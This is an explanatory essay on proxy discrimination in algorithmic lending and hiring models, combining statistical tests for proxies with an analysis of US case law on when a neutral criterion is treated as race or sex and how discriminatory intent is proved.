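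Association is the squared correlation between the component and the trait, and influence compares the component's variation to the output's. The model has proxy use if any component reaches a chosen threshold on both. Association is 0.86 for X but only 0.16 for veteran status, so a threshold of 0.8 would flag X but not veteran status, however heavily the employer relied on it. The definition is therefore a poor fit for proxies that work in only one direction.

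Besides asking whether a proxy is associated with the trait and whether the model uses it, Tschantz considers two causal conditions. The first, *substitution*, holds if the model uses the proxy because it isn't allowed to use the trait. The second holds if the use is *consequential*, meaning that it produces a difference in results between groups. A model can use a proxy without meeting either condition. Ridge regression, for instance, might use a person's high school whether or not race was available, which would not be substitution. Tschantz doesn't think any set of these conditions is strictly necessary and sufficient, but the more of them hold, and the more strongly, the more reason there is to speak of proxy discrimination.

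### Proxies made of many variables

Yeom and colleagues search through a model's components because a proxy may combine several inputs. In one of their illustrations, one input has a lot of influence but too weak an association with the trait to count as a proxy, and another has a strong association but too little influence. A component made up of 70 percent of the first input's term and all of the second's exceeds both thresholds, so a reviewer who checked the inputs one by one would miss it.

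Variables that each predict group membership weakly can also predict it well together. Suppose that half of a lender's applicants belong to a group, and that the lender records 25 facts about each applicant, each true of 65 percent of members and 35 percent of everyone else. A guess based on any one fact is right 65 percent of the time. If the facts are independent within each group, a guess based on the majority of the 25 is right 94 percent of the time. Real facts are correlated, as zip code and high school are, so combining them would usually help less.

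*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses the researchers' term *redundant encoding* for information about a protected class that remains in other data. The amount that remains varies greatly from one dataset to another. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues trained models on seven datasets to predict a protected trait from all the other data, repeating each test ten times. They scored the models with the ranking measure of accuracy described earlier, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

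| Data | Trait to recover | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.998 |
| Adults' incomes | Marital status | 0.99 |
| Violent crime rates | Race | 0.98 |
| Adults' incomes | Sex | 0.93 |
| Photographs of skin conditions | Skin type | 0.89 |
| German credit records | Age (over 25 or not) | 0.79 |
| Criminal reoffending | Race | 0.69 |
| Census data on employment | Race | 0.68 |

The X-rays are the clearest case of a combined proxy, since no single pixel reveals anyone's sex. The results for adults' incomes partly reflect single revealing values, because Sharma found "husband" and "wife" in those data. The crime data describe communities, not individuals. Scores were below 0.7 in the two datasets that test whether an individual's race can be recovered, so a model cannot always work out race from the other data.

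Another experiment by Ceccon and colleagues shows why the strength of the proxies matters. They relabeled women in the training data who earned more than $50,000 as earning less, then tested the resulting models on accurate data. Without the false labels, the model correctly identified high earners 8 percentage points more often among men than among women. The gap grew to 21 points when they relabeled a fifth of the high-earning women, and to 55 when they relabeled all of them. Relabeling high-earning minority workers in the census data the same way widened the gap only from 5 to 9 points, a change that was not statistically significant. A model can learn a bias against a group only to the extent that its inputs distinguish that group from others. When the researchers removed the most revealing inputs one at a time, the false labels had less effect.

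These scores measure how well someone could infer the protected class from the inputs if they tried. A model that predicts income or repayment weights its inputs differently from a model built to predict sex, and its output may reveal much less about sex. Determining whether a lender's model discriminates through a combined proxy requires examining that model, as Datta and colleagues propose.

Fagan's argument is hard to apply to combined proxies because it concerns a college that knows what one variable reveals and could do without it. A lender might know that each of its inputs is only loosely correlated with race without knowing that their weighted sum tracks race closely. Dropping any one input might change very little. Dropping all of them is seldom practical because, as Yang and Dobbie argue in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), nearly every input correlates with race. The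 less discriminatory alternative would then have to be a different model, not just a different variable.

### Proxy power and the 5 percent cap

Fagan's measure of proxy power applies to a whole model, so in principle it covers combined proxies too. His intuitive version multiplies each variable's correlation with race by its importance to the prediction and adds the results. In his example, one model predicts repayment from a credit score, income and age, and another uses "digital footprint" variables such as device type and email provider. Both are 95 percent accurate. Race indirectly explains 8 percent of the variation in repayment through the credit-score model and 5 percent through the digital-footprint model, so the lender should use that one.

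Fagan admits that multiplying and adding in this way can give wrong answers, partly because two variables carrying the same information about race would count twice. He therefore offers a "Cumulative R-squared" test. R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. An analyst measures it before and after adding race to the model. If it rises from 65 to 70 percent, Fagan says that race explains 5 percent of repayment in that model. When two models are compared, the one with the smaller rise has less proxy power.

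He also suggests that courts and regulators might eventually set a cap on how much adding race can raise R-squared, perhaps 5 percent, to allow for measurement error. If the increase were 4 percent in one model and 6 percent in another, the lender would have to choose the first. If both were below the cap, the difference would have no legal effect, and a lender with one such model could stop looking for a better one. Courts and regulators could adjust the cap to 3 or 6 percent as models changed.

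The rise in R-squared measures only what race adds to the variables already in the model. If the model already contains a perfect substitute for race, race adds nothing, so the measure is zero even though the proxy is as strong as possible. The earlier example of the bank and two schools, where 90 percent of white borrowers and 80 percent of Black borrowers repay, shows the measure shrinking as the proxy gets stronger.

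| Largest group's share at each school | Gap between the two schools' estimates | R-squared with school alone | Rise when race is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0 points | 0 percent | 1.96 percent |
| 70 percent | 4 points | 0.31 percent | 1.65 percent |
| 95 percent | 9 points | 1.59 percent | 0.37 percent |
| 100 percent | 10 points | 1.96 percent | 0 percent |

As the school becomes a better proxy, more of the racial gap returns to the bank's estimates and the measured proxy power falls. The test would therefore favor fully segregated schools as a predictor over schools that reveal nothing about race. A 5 percent cap would not help, because every figure in the last column is already below it. Even a model that openly included race would pass with a score of zero. Fagan warns that the test can mislead if a model is biased or if one model has many more variables than another, but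 giving better proxies lower scores is a more basic fault. In his own example, the model that scored 4 percent might have scored low because its variables already contained more information about race.

A better method is to add race to the model and see how the weight on the school changes. In the bank's model, when each school is 95 percent one group, the school is worth 9 points before race is added and nothing afterward. Fagan does the same with marital status in his divorce example. Yang and Dobbie use the same general idea to separate an input's own contribution from the part that comes from its correlation with race, and they propose two ways to remove that part. In data from New York City's pretrial system, they found substantial proxy effects in nearly all commonly used kinds of algorithm, and both of their alternatives substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained.

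This method also fails when the match is perfect. Tschantz points out that if two variables predict an outcome equally well, ridge regression may split the weight evenly between them, while lasso, which drops unneeded inputs, may drop either one. The analyst could conclude that the school is a proxy for race or that race is a proxy for the school. But an analyst can identify a perfect proxy without regression, because a table of race by school would have two empty cells.

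## When US courts treat a proxy as the protected class itself

Fagan suggests at one point that a college using a near-perfect proxy for race is liable as if it had used race, whatever it intended. American courts have occasionally reasoned this way, treating a rule with a facially neutral criterion as a facial classification, meaning a rule that names the protected class. A claimant who shows a facial classification does not need to prove hostility toward the class, and the defendant has to justify the rule as if the rule named the class.

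### Ancestry and the right to vote

In 1910 Oklahoma amended its constitution to make voters pass a literacy test. The amendment exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on or before January 1, 1866, or who lived abroad at that time, along with their lineal descendants. The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny the vote on account of race, came four years after that date, and in 1866 only eight northern states let Black people vote. The exemption therefore covered almost every white Oklahoman and almost no Black ones. In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this "grandfather clause", and the literacy test with it because the two were inseparable. Chief Justice White wrote that although the clause did not expressly exclude anyone because of race, its standard "inherently brings that result into existence".

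The Court struck down the clause because of the date it used. White could see no reason for choosing a time before the Fifteenth Amendment except to bring back the voting rules that the amendment had outlawed. The Court did not measure how closely the clause tracked race, even though a Black man whose grandfather had voted in Massachusetts would have been exempt.

*Rice v. Cayetano* (2000) concerned elections for the trustees of Hawaii's Office of Hawaiian Affairs, which runs programs for Native Hawaiians. Only "Hawaiians" could vote, and the state defined them as descendants of the people who lived in the islands in 1778. Harold Rice, a white man born and raised in Hawaii, did not qualify. The definition matched no race exactly. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, explains that it excluded people of entirely Polynesian descent if none of their ancestors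 had lived in Hawaii in 1778, but included people who traced one sixty-fourth of their ancestry to the islands.

The Supreme Court held that the state was nevertheless using ancestry as a proxy for race. It reasoned that the islands had been isolated for centuries, that their inhabitants shared physical characteristics and a culture by 1778, and that the state wanted to preserve them as a distinct people. The drafters had changed "races" in an earlier version of the definition to "peoples" and admitted that such changes were cosmetic.

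### Gray hair, yarmulkes and group homes

Election law does not govern a bank's lending, so an applicant who wanted a court to treat the high school variable as race would need support from the statutes that bind private lenders. That support consists mostly of remarks in cases decided on other grounds.

The best-known remark comes from Judge Cudahy's opinion in *McWright v. Alexander* (1992). Debra McWright, who could not bear children because of polio, worked for the U.S. Department of Education and wanted leave to care for a child she was adopting. The department told her to name exact dates or finish all her pending work first. Unlike a pregnant woman, someone waiting to adopt often cannot say even roughly when she will need leave. The trial judge dismissed McWright's claim of disability discrimination, partly because the rule would have equally burdened a fertile woman who chose to adopt.

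The court of appeals revived the claim. Cudahy warned that an employer may not use a neutral criterion to evade the ban on intentional discrimination, and gave gray hair as an example. A few young people have gray hair, but he thought it tracked age closely enough that an employer could use it to discriminate by age. He called such cases "constructive" disparate treatment. The court did not hold that the leave rule was a proxy for infertility, and Cudahy called his own thoughts on how it might be one "mere judicial speculation". He also let the suit proceed because McWright could argue disparate impact and might still prove intent in the ordinary way. She alleged that her supervisor had assigned her three new cases the day after she agreed to finish her existing ones.

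The Supreme Court also addressed the subject in an aside, in *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993). Abortion clinics had sued protesters for blocking their entrances. The clinics relied on a Reconstruction-era conspiracy law that requires proof of hostility toward a class, and argued that opposing abortion was hostility toward women. Justice Scalia accepted that if people target an activity for no rational reason, and mainly one class engages in it, a court can readily presume an intent to disfavor that class. "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews," he wrote. But he rejected the clinics' argument because people oppose abortion for reasons unrelated to any view of women.

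A footnote to Judge Reinhardt's opinion in *Pacific Shores Properties, LLC v. City of Newport Beach* (2013) gives a fuller definition. Newport Beach, California, wanted fewer homes for people recovering from addiction, whom federal housing law protects as disabled. In 2008 it changed its definition of a household to require a single written lease and residents who choose one another. The recovery homes met neither condition, so the change closed most residential areas to new ones and required permits for existing ones. The city also barred boarding houses and fraternities from residential zones, though few if any existed there. It did not restrict vacation rentals. The trial judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because the city had treated some other group housing just as badly.

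The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sent the case back for trial. It held that evidence of a discriminatory purpose was enough, even if the city was willing to hurt other people in the process. That evidence included a council member's promise of "No new ones anywhere" and a city official's prediction of 40 percent fewer beds. In the footnote, Reinhardt distinguished this kind of case from proxy discrimination, where the criteria are "almost exclusively" indicators of membership in the disfavored group. He called the difference one of degree and gave no percentage. The footnote was not necessary to the result, and he did not apply it to the city's definition of a household. The holding itself was also controversial. Five judges dissented when the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Pacific Shores* in 2014, and they called the panel's theory "entirely unprecedented".

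### How the aside reached a holding

Reinhardt's footnote reappeared six years later in a voting case, *Davis v. Guam* (2019). Guam planned to let only "Native Inhabitants" vote on whether they favored independence, free association with the United States, or statehood. The law defined Native Inhabitants as people who became U.S. citizens under the Organic Act of 1950, and their descendants. Arnold Davis, a resident who did not qualify, sued. Judge Berzon, writing for the Ninth Circuit, held that the definition was a proxy for being Chamorro, a member of the island's indigenous people, and that using it to restrict the vote violated the Fifteenth Amendment.

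Unlike *Guinn* and *Rice*, this decision includes a measure of how closely the proxy matched the protected class. In 1950, 45.6 percent of Guam's population was Chamorro, compared with 98.6 percent of those who probably gained citizenship through the Act. The 98.6 percent figure describes the ancestors rather than the people who would have voted half a century later, some of whom might have had only one Chamorro grandparent.

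Berzon relied more heavily on where the definition came from. A 1997 Guam law had called the same vote for the "Chamorro People" and defined them in nearly the same way. In March 2000, a month after *Rice*, the legislature replaced the word "Chamorro" and kept almost everything else. Guam argued that its category was political because it depended on an act of Congress. Berzon answered that Oklahoma's grandfather clause had also depended on earlier laws, and that a voting rule doesn't become neutral by incorporating an older racial distinction.

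Berzon quoted Reinhardt's definition and added that in proxy cases the fit is so close that a court can infer a racial classification "without more". If this were a general rule, it would give Fagan nearly everything he needs. But Berzon had much more evidence than the close fit, and she expressly left open whether ancestry can be a proxy for race outside the Fifteenth Amendment. That amendment is also unusually strict, because no justification can make a racial voting rule lawful.

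Berzon did not find that Guam was hostile to anyone, and she declined to equate its stated purpose, self-determination for a colonized people, with the racial animus behind *Guinn*, but this good motive did not help Guam's case. Guam's legislature plainly meant to single out the Chamorro, though, so the case does not show that a court would treat a proxy as race if whoever used it had no interest in the group.

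### Close links that did not suffice

In other cases the link was at least as close, but the claimants lost. In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), a California program insured workers against pay lost to disability but did not cover normal pregnancy. The exclusion affected only women, but the Supreme Court found no classification by sex because the program divided people into pregnant women and nonpregnant persons, and the second group included both sexes. The state wanted to keep the program self-supporting without raising workers' contributions. The Court said the claimants could still have won by showing that the distinction was a pretext for discriminating against women, but they had not shown it.

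The Court followed this reasoning in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025). Tennessee bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, which is distress from a mismatch between a person's sex and their gender identity. Doctors may still prescribe the same drugs to minors for other conditions, such as unusually early puberty. The Court held, 6–3, that the law classifies by age and medical use. It accepted that only transgender minors seek the banned treatment, but noted that both transgender and other minors may receive the drugs for other conditions. It found no pretext for discrimination and accepted the state's concern about medical risks as a sufficient reason for the law.

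In *Kadel v. Folwell* (2024), the Fourth Circuit treated a gender dysphoria diagnosis as a proxy for being transgender and ruled against state health plans that refused to cover treatment for the condition. The Supreme Court vacated that decision soon after deciding *Skrmetti* and told the Fourth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of that ruling.

In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), a prosecutor removed Latino jurors from a trial with Spanish-speaking witnesses. He explained that two of them, who spoke Spanish, had hesitated when he asked whether they would accept the interpreter's translation. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the trial judge was entitled to believe him. Four justices added, as an aside, that in some communities a court might have to treat proficiency in a language as a surrogate for race. Two others, whose votes were needed for a majority, thought that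 a close correlation with race could never be enough by itself to prove discrimination.

Courts have taken a similar view of hair. In *Rogers v. American Airlines* (1981), Renee Rogers, a Black employee, challenged a ban on all-braided hairstyles, including cornrows, as race discrimination. A federal trial judge dismissed that claim, reasoning that the rule applied to everyone and that a hairstyle, unlike hair texture, is easy to change. His ruling binds no other court, but the Eleventh Circuit reasoned similarly in *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016), where a company withdrew a Black applicant's job offer because she refused to cut off her locs. The court held that Title VII protects traits people are born with, not cultural practices, however closely those practices are associated with race.

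*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* objects that eye color and height are also inborn, yet nobody calls them proxies for race. The requirement would exclude most of the variables that critics of algorithms worry about, such as zip code, income and arrest history. It also fits badly with the examples courts often use, since people can dye gray hair and take off a yarmulke. Legislatures have overridden some of these results. Congress added pregnancy to Title VII's definition of sex discrimination in 1978, and more than 20 states have banned discrimination against hairstyles associated with race.

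### What separates the two lines

The percentage match between proxy and protected class does not by itself separate the cases claimants won from those they lost. The match was 98.6 percent in *Davis v. Guam*, which the claimant won, but 100 percent in *Geduldig* and *Skrmetti* and 98 percent in *Feeney*, all of which the claimants lost. The cases look more consistent when the share of the proxy group that belongs to the protected class is measured separately from the share of the protected class that belongs to the proxy group.

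| Case or example | People the rule singles out | How many of them are in the class | How much of the class it reaches | Treated as the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guinn* | Oklahomans who had to take the test | Nearly all | Nearly all | Yes |
| *Rice* | Descendants of Hawaii's people in 1778 | All, at least in part | Nearly all | Yes |
| *Davis v. Guam* | Citizens under the 1950 Act and their descendants | 98.6 percent in 1950 | Nearly all on Guam | Yes |
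| *Geduldig* | Workers absent through normal pregnancy | All | Few at any one time | No |
| *Skrmetti* | Minors seeking treatment for gender dysphoria | All | Some | No |
| *McWright* | People with gray hair | Nearly all | Many | Yes, in an aside |
| *Bray* | People who wear yarmulkes | Nearly all | A minority | Yes, in an aside |

In the three voting cases, the criterion covered nearly everyone in the class and few people outside it. In *Geduldig* and *Skrmetti*, it covered only members of the class but left out many of them, and the Court gave this as its reason for not treating the criterion as the class itself. The direction of the overlap therefore explains the Supreme Court's holdings fairly well, but not its asides. By the reasoning in *Geduldig*, a tax on yarmulkes would not be a tax on Jews, even though nearly all wearers are Jews, because the non-wearers include most Jews along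 with everyone else.

Scalia explained in *Bray* that nobody has a sensible reason to tax yarmulkes apart from who wears them. This suggests asking whether the criterion would still serve its purpose if it were unrelated to the class. If men became pregnant as often as women, leaving pregnancy out would still have saved California money. A prosecutor would still worry about jurors who might ignore the interpreter, whatever the jurors' ethnicity. But if Black and white men had been equally free to vote in 1866, Oklahoma's clause would have been pointless. Hawaii and Guam had sincere reasons, but those reasons also depended on the group, because both wanted to give a particular people its own vote.

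Whether there was an independent reason explains both the holdings and the asides better than direction does. This is also close to Fagan's argument for inferring a racial purpose once the lawful goal no longer explains the choice. But these courts accepted a plausible reason without asking whether another criterion would have served it as well. In *Geduldig*, for example, the Court did not require California to look for the same savings elsewhere. The cases neither contradict nor adopt Fagan's view that a weaker proxy matters.

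*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* questions whether any formal property unites the decisions and argues that judges rely on an unexamined "racial common sense". Some comparisons support this. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference at the Bureau of Indian Affairs for members of recognized tribes with at least one-quarter "Indian blood". It called the preference political because tribes are partly self-governing. In *Rice*, Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, thought Hawaii's rule was also political because it gave a once sovereign people some control over its own affairs, but the majority disagreed. Both rules used descent and both had a reason related to self-government, so the outcome depended on how the Court saw each group.

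In his *Students for Fair Admissions* concurrence, Justice Thomas argued that laws passed after the Civil War to help "freedmen" were race neutral because not all Black Americans had been slaves. The 1860 census counted about 89 percent of Black Americans as enslaved, and nearly all enslaved people were Black. That is a much closer match than the one between pregnancy and sex. His opinion is not binding, and it is hard to reconcile with the statement in *Rice* that a classification does not become neutral merely by leaving out some members of a race. But it suggests that at least one current justice would require a nearly perfect match before treating a proxy as race itself.

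### A feature in a model

Suppose the bank in the earlier example refuses everyone with the variable X, which matches group B almost perfectly. This looks much more like *Guinn* than *Geduldig*, because the rule excludes 95 percent of group B and only 15 of the 700 people it accepts belong to the group. Those 15 might be enough to make X neutral if a court followed Thomas, but they would not be enough if it followed *Rice*.

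The bank's reason for using X would then matter most. If people with X default more often than other members of their own group, the bank has a reason that doesn't depend on group membership. If X predicts default only because members of B default more often, it works only through the class, as the year 1866 did in Oklahoma. This test is close to Prince and Schwarcz's, and just as hard to apply to a near-perfect proxy. Courts may also hesitate because a training process selected X, whereas a legislature or the drafters of a constitution wrote the criterion in every decision that treated a proxy as the class. The comparison with Guam would be strongest if the bank had once used group membership openly, removed it on legal advice and added X a month later with nearly the same results.

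Fagan's high school example is a weaker case because the link between school and race runs in only one direction. Nearly all the graduates of a segregated school may be Black, but most Black applicants went to other schools, so a rule against that school's graduates resembles a rule against gray hair. The applicant would have to rely on asides in court opinions and argue that the college or bank has no independent reason to care about the school.

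Models rarely reject every applicant who has a particular feature, and X may be one of hundreds of features and change an applicant's score by only a few points. If X counted as race, its small effect would not by itself excuse the bank. Harvard considered race alongside grades, essays and many other factors, and the Supreme Court still held that it was classifying applicants by race. It is harder to persuade a court that X is equivalent to race, because the court may reach a different answer if it examines the model's decisions rather than the feature itself.

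Suppose the bank's model rejects 160 of the 1,000 applicants. With X among its features, it rejects 90 of the 300 people who have X and 70 of the 700 who don't. Without X, it would reject 60 and 100. Including X therefore leads to 30 more rejections among people with X and 30 fewer among everyone else. If the model rejects members of B at the same rate as other people with the same value of X, about 87 of the 160 rejected applicants belong to B. That is only 54 percent of those rejected and only 29 percent of the group. The model's decisions look like an ordinary case of disparate impact, but X fits B as closely as many of the criteria in the table. Harvard's case supports judging the model by the feature, since the Court did not require rejection itself to match race.

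*Williams v. Dart* (2020), discussed in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, is the decision closest to a case about a model with several proxies. The sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, refused to release some defendants whom judges had granted bail, after reviewing their charges, arrest histories and neighborhoods. Four in five of the more than 80 people he held were Black. The Seventh Circuit allowed their equal protection claim to proceed, reasoning that neighborhood was a plausible proxy for race in a city as segregated as Chicago, and that arrest history was too, given the allegations about the city's police. But the court treated the criteria as grounds for inferring intent to discriminate and did not hold that using them was itself a racial classification.

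If a model has no feature like X and reconstructs race from hundreds of weak correlates, no single criterion fits the class, so the claimant would have to ask the court to treat a weighted sum of the correlates as the criterion. The reasoning in *Guinn* doesn't rule this out, since the Oklahoma clause also combined conditions on voting rights, residence abroad and descent. But the claimant would need access to the model and an expert to find the sum, whereas Oklahoma's voters could read the conditions in their constitution.

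## Knowing about a proxy and intending to discriminate

If a court does not treat the high school variable as race itself, the applicant has to prove that the bank used it for a discriminatory purpose. Fagan's argument relies heavily on what the bank knew. The main obstacle to this argument is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that legislators knew their law would harm women and still ruled for the state.

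### The veterans' preference

Helen Feeney joined the Massachusetts civil service in 1963. In 1971 she got the second-highest score on an exam for a post with the state's dental board. State law ranked every veteran who passed ahead of everyone else, so she placed sixth, behind five male veterans, and a veteran with a lower score got the job. Two years later she got the third-highest score for a post at a mental health center and ranked behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had scored lower. She lost her job in 1975, when the state abolished her agency. The veterans' rule covered about 60 percent of the state's public jobs.

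When she sued, over 98 percent of the veterans in Massachusetts were men and 1.8 percent were women. Of the people the state appointed between 1963 and 1973, 54 percent of the men and 1.8 percent of the women were veterans. The two 1.8 percent figures are equal only by coincidence.

One of the trial judges compared the harm to women to a coin toss, in which heads must be down if tails is up, and asked how anyone could call such an inevitable result unintended. Justice Stewart, writing for seven justices, agreed that the legislators must have known that most veterans were men, so in one sense they did intend the harm. But he held that a discriminatory purpose is more than "intent as awareness of consequences". It requires that the legislature "selected or reaffirmed" the preference at least partly "because of" its adverse effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it.

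Stewart found no evidence of that. The law had always defined veterans without regard to sex, and in 1943 the legislature extended it to women in unofficial auxiliary units. The preference began as help for aging Civil War veterans, when it kept few women out of jobs. Feeney had conceded that the preference was not a pretext. Justice Stevens added that it disadvantaged 1,867,000 men as well as 2,954,000 women, which he thought was too many men for a law meant to favor men.

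Stewart wrote in a footnote that knowledge of the harm can still be evidence of intent. When harm to a group is as inevitable as it was here, a court can draw "a strong inference" that the legislature wanted it. But he called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and this one was not enough to prove intent because the harm was essentially an unavoidable consequence of a legitimate policy and the law's history indicated that the legislature did not want it.

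The first of those reasons fits a bank less well. Massachusetts wanted to reward veterans, which required asking who was a veteran. A bank considers an applicant's school only to predict repayment, and there are other ways to predict it, so the harm may well be avoidable.

Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, would have required the state to prove that sex played no part in its choice, because the foreseeable harm fell so heavily on women. Until 1971, the preference did not apply when an agency asked for a woman, which in practice meant clerical and secretarial jobs. Marshall took this as evidence that legislators understood the law's effect on women and wanted to soften it only for jobs women traditionally held. Under his approach, a bank that knew about its proxy would have to prove that the protected trait played no part in its decision to use it, while the majority's rule leaves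 the applicant to find further evidence of intent.

Four weeks after *Feeney*, the Court ruled for claimants who had relied partly on what officials knew. *Intent & Equal Protection* (1983), a law review article, therefore went too far when it argued that *Feeney* had made the intent standard "virtually useless" as a test of discrimination.

### Knowledge as one factor among several

Courts usually look for discriminatory purpose using factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 subsidized, racially integrated townhouses in a Chicago suburb where 27 of the 64,000 residents were Black. The land was zoned only for single-family homes, and the village board voted 6–1 against rezoning it. Minorities made up 18 percent of the area's population but 40 percent of the people whose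 incomes would have qualified them for the project.

Justice Powell wrote that a court should start with the effect of a decision, which is seldom enough by itself to prove intent. It should then consider the history behind the decision, the events leading up to it, any departure from the usual procedure or criteria, and what the decision-makers said or read at the time, including minutes and reports. Nearly all of this evidence favored the village. It had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959, its policy on where apartments could go predated the project, and the minutes were almost entirely about zoning. Powell thought it would have been "a far different case" if the village had changed the zoning when it learned of the plans.

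A claimant does not have to show that race was the only motive or the main one. If race was one motive, the village could still have won by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. A bank could test that defense more easily than a village can, by rerunning the applicant's file through the model with the high school left out. The result might depend on whether the bank only deleted the variable or also retrained the model, since retraining would shift some of the school's weight to zip code and other inputs.

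Four weeks after *Feeney*, in *Columbus Board of Education v. Penick* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a finding that the school board in Columbus, Ohio, had intentionally segregated its schools. The board built 103 schools between 1950 and 1975, and 87 of them opened with racially identifiable student bodies. Officials and local groups had often warned the board that its choice of sites would have this effect. When the city took over part of a neighboring district, the board's staff drew up two sets of attendance zones, one of which would have reduced segregation. The board chose the other, and the trial judge did not believe it had educational reasons for doing so.

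Justice White's majority opinion repeated that foreseeable effects alone do not violate the Constitution. But he approved the trial judge's view that keeping to a policy "with full knowledge of the predictable effects" is "one factor among many others" from which a court may infer intent. The other factors were strong in Columbus, where the board had openly run separate Black schools in 1954 and had been under a duty to undo that system ever since. Few lenders have a record like that, so a claimant would need more evidence of intent from the bank's emails and reports than the students needed from the board's records.

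### The word "knowingly" in the Justice Department's manual

In the Department of Justice's *Title VI Legal Manual*, a guide for agencies that fund schools, hospitals and local governments, an intent claim alleges that the recipient treated people differently or "knowingly caused them harm because of their race, color, or national origin". That phrase includes "because of" as well as "knowingly", and the Department quoted the test from *Feeney* a few paragraphs later, so the passage seems to support Fagan only if "knowingly" is read alone.

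The manual lists awareness of the effect as evidence of intent and describes several cases in which it helped the plaintiffs. In *Almendares v. Palmer* (2003), Spanish-speaking applicants for food stamps alleged that Ohio agencies kept failing to provide bilingual services despite knowing that this hurt Spanish speakers. In *Pryor v. NCAA* (2002), the college sports association raised the academic requirements for athletic scholarships, knowing that fewer Black athletes would qualify. The courts allowed both claims to proceed. The claim against the association was stronger because the association had adopted the rule specifically to raise academic standards among Black athletes, so it had acted on their race and not merely foreseen the effect.

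Both courts ruled before trial, when the claimants only had to allege enough facts, not prove them. The Department of Justice also quoted *Pacific Shores*, the case about recovery homes, for the rule that "any indication of discriminatory motive" may be enough to send a case to trial. Feeney lost after the trial court had heard the evidence and found no such motive. A bank's knowledge may therefore be enough for an applicant to defeat the bank's early attempts to have the case dismissed and gain access to its files, but not enough to win.

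It is unclear whether the manual is still official guidance. The Department removed it from its website in March 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *DOJ Narrowed Title VI Enforcement and Limited Access to Title VI Resources* (2025). The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Policy Watch* distinguishes guidance the administration formally withdrew from guidance it only took offline, and notes that the underlying laws remain in effect either way. The manual's chapter on disparate impact is out of date in any case, because the Department repealed its Title VI impact rules in the Federal Register (2025). The chapter on intent mostly summarizes court decisions, which the Department cannot repeal. The law firm Jenner & Block expects unequal effects to remain important as evidence of intent (*DOJ Eliminates Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VI*).

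### Acting on a supposed correlation

An employer can know about a correlation without relying on it. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired Walter Biggins when he was 62 and apparently a few weeks short of qualifying for his pension. It replaced him with a 35-year-old, and a jury awarded him $565,000 (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The court of appeals upheld the verdict, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected its reasoning. Justice O'Connor wrote that the pension depended on years of service, which are "analytically distinct" from age. Older workers tend to have served longer, but an employer can count years of service and ignore age. A federal court of appeals later applied the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Francis W. Parker School*, where a school had refused to hire a teacher over salary.

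*Age Proxy Doctrine*, a law review note on the case, explains that O'Connor's opinion did not, however, rule out liability for an employer that assumes a neutral factor correlates with age and acts on that assumption. For example, a company might fire people close to their pensions because it assumes they are old and wants younger staff. Even if that assumption were mostly wrong, the company would have used pension status to find older workers. The reason for using the proxy therefore matters more here than how closely the proxy tracks age.

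This helps with a lender that *Feeney* seems to protect. An analyst tells a bank that an applicant's high school predicts default only because it reveals race, and the bank keeps using it because it improves the predictions. The bank could say that it wants profit and that Black applicants lose out in spite of its wishes. But the veterans' preference in *Feeney* would have served its purpose just as well if half of all veterans had been women, whereas the bank's variable would be useless if it revealed nothing about race. By using the variable, the bank acts on an assumed correlation between race and default.

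*North Carolina State Conference of NAACP v. McCrory* (2016), a decision described in the Justice Department's manual, supports this reading. North Carolina's legislature requested data on voting practices, which showed that African Americans disproportionately used early voting, same-day registration and voting outside their own precinct. The legislature then restricted "all—and only" the practices that African Americans disproportionately used. The Fourth Circuit found intentional discrimination, although it also concluded that the legislature was trying to entrench itself against people who tended to vote for the other party. A legislature that targets Black voters to win elections is still targeting them because of race, and the same should be true of a lender that targets Black applicants to make money. Many white people also vote early, so the case shows that a proxy need not be near-perfect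 when there is good evidence of why someone chose it.

### Whose intention counts

An algorithm has no intentions, and Hellman and Bains both observe that the people behind it seldom mean to discriminate. Some people conclude that a disparate treatment claim must fail when a model selects its own features.

The usual reply is that the intention need not be in the software, which has no more intentions than Duke Power's aptitude tests had. People choose the training data, decide which variables the model may use, approve the result and keep it running, and Stewart's phrase "selected or reaffirmed" covers keeping a policy as well as adopting it. The reply is sound, but it helps the applicant only if someone made a decision about the proxy. A committee that approved a model with 800 inputs after looking at its overall accuracy intended to use the model, but it may never have thought about the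 high school.

Knowledge is also scattered. Suppose a vendor trains a credit model and sells it to several banks:

- The vendor's developers know the inputs and their weights, and they can test how closely each input tracks race in the training data. They may not know who applies to a particular bank, which affects how close the proxy is there.
- The vendor's managers may know of complaints from other customers that no single bank has heard about.
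- The bank knows its applicants and whom it refused. It may not know which inputs the vendor used, if the vendor treats them as a trade secret.
- A branch manager may see only a score and a short list of reasons, but could notice that graduates of one school keep getting turned down.

An applicant has to connect the knowledge to whoever made the decision. The Justice Department's manual notes that courts have not treated remarks by people who took no part in a decision as direct evidence of its purpose. In *Arlington Heights*, the trial judge thought hostility to minorities might have motivated some residents who spoke against the townhouses, but found that it had not motivated the village. An email from a prejudiced engineer would likewise prove little about a bank's purpose if the engineer had nothing to do with the credit model. It would prove much more if the engineer had chosen the variables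 and the committee had approved them without asking why.

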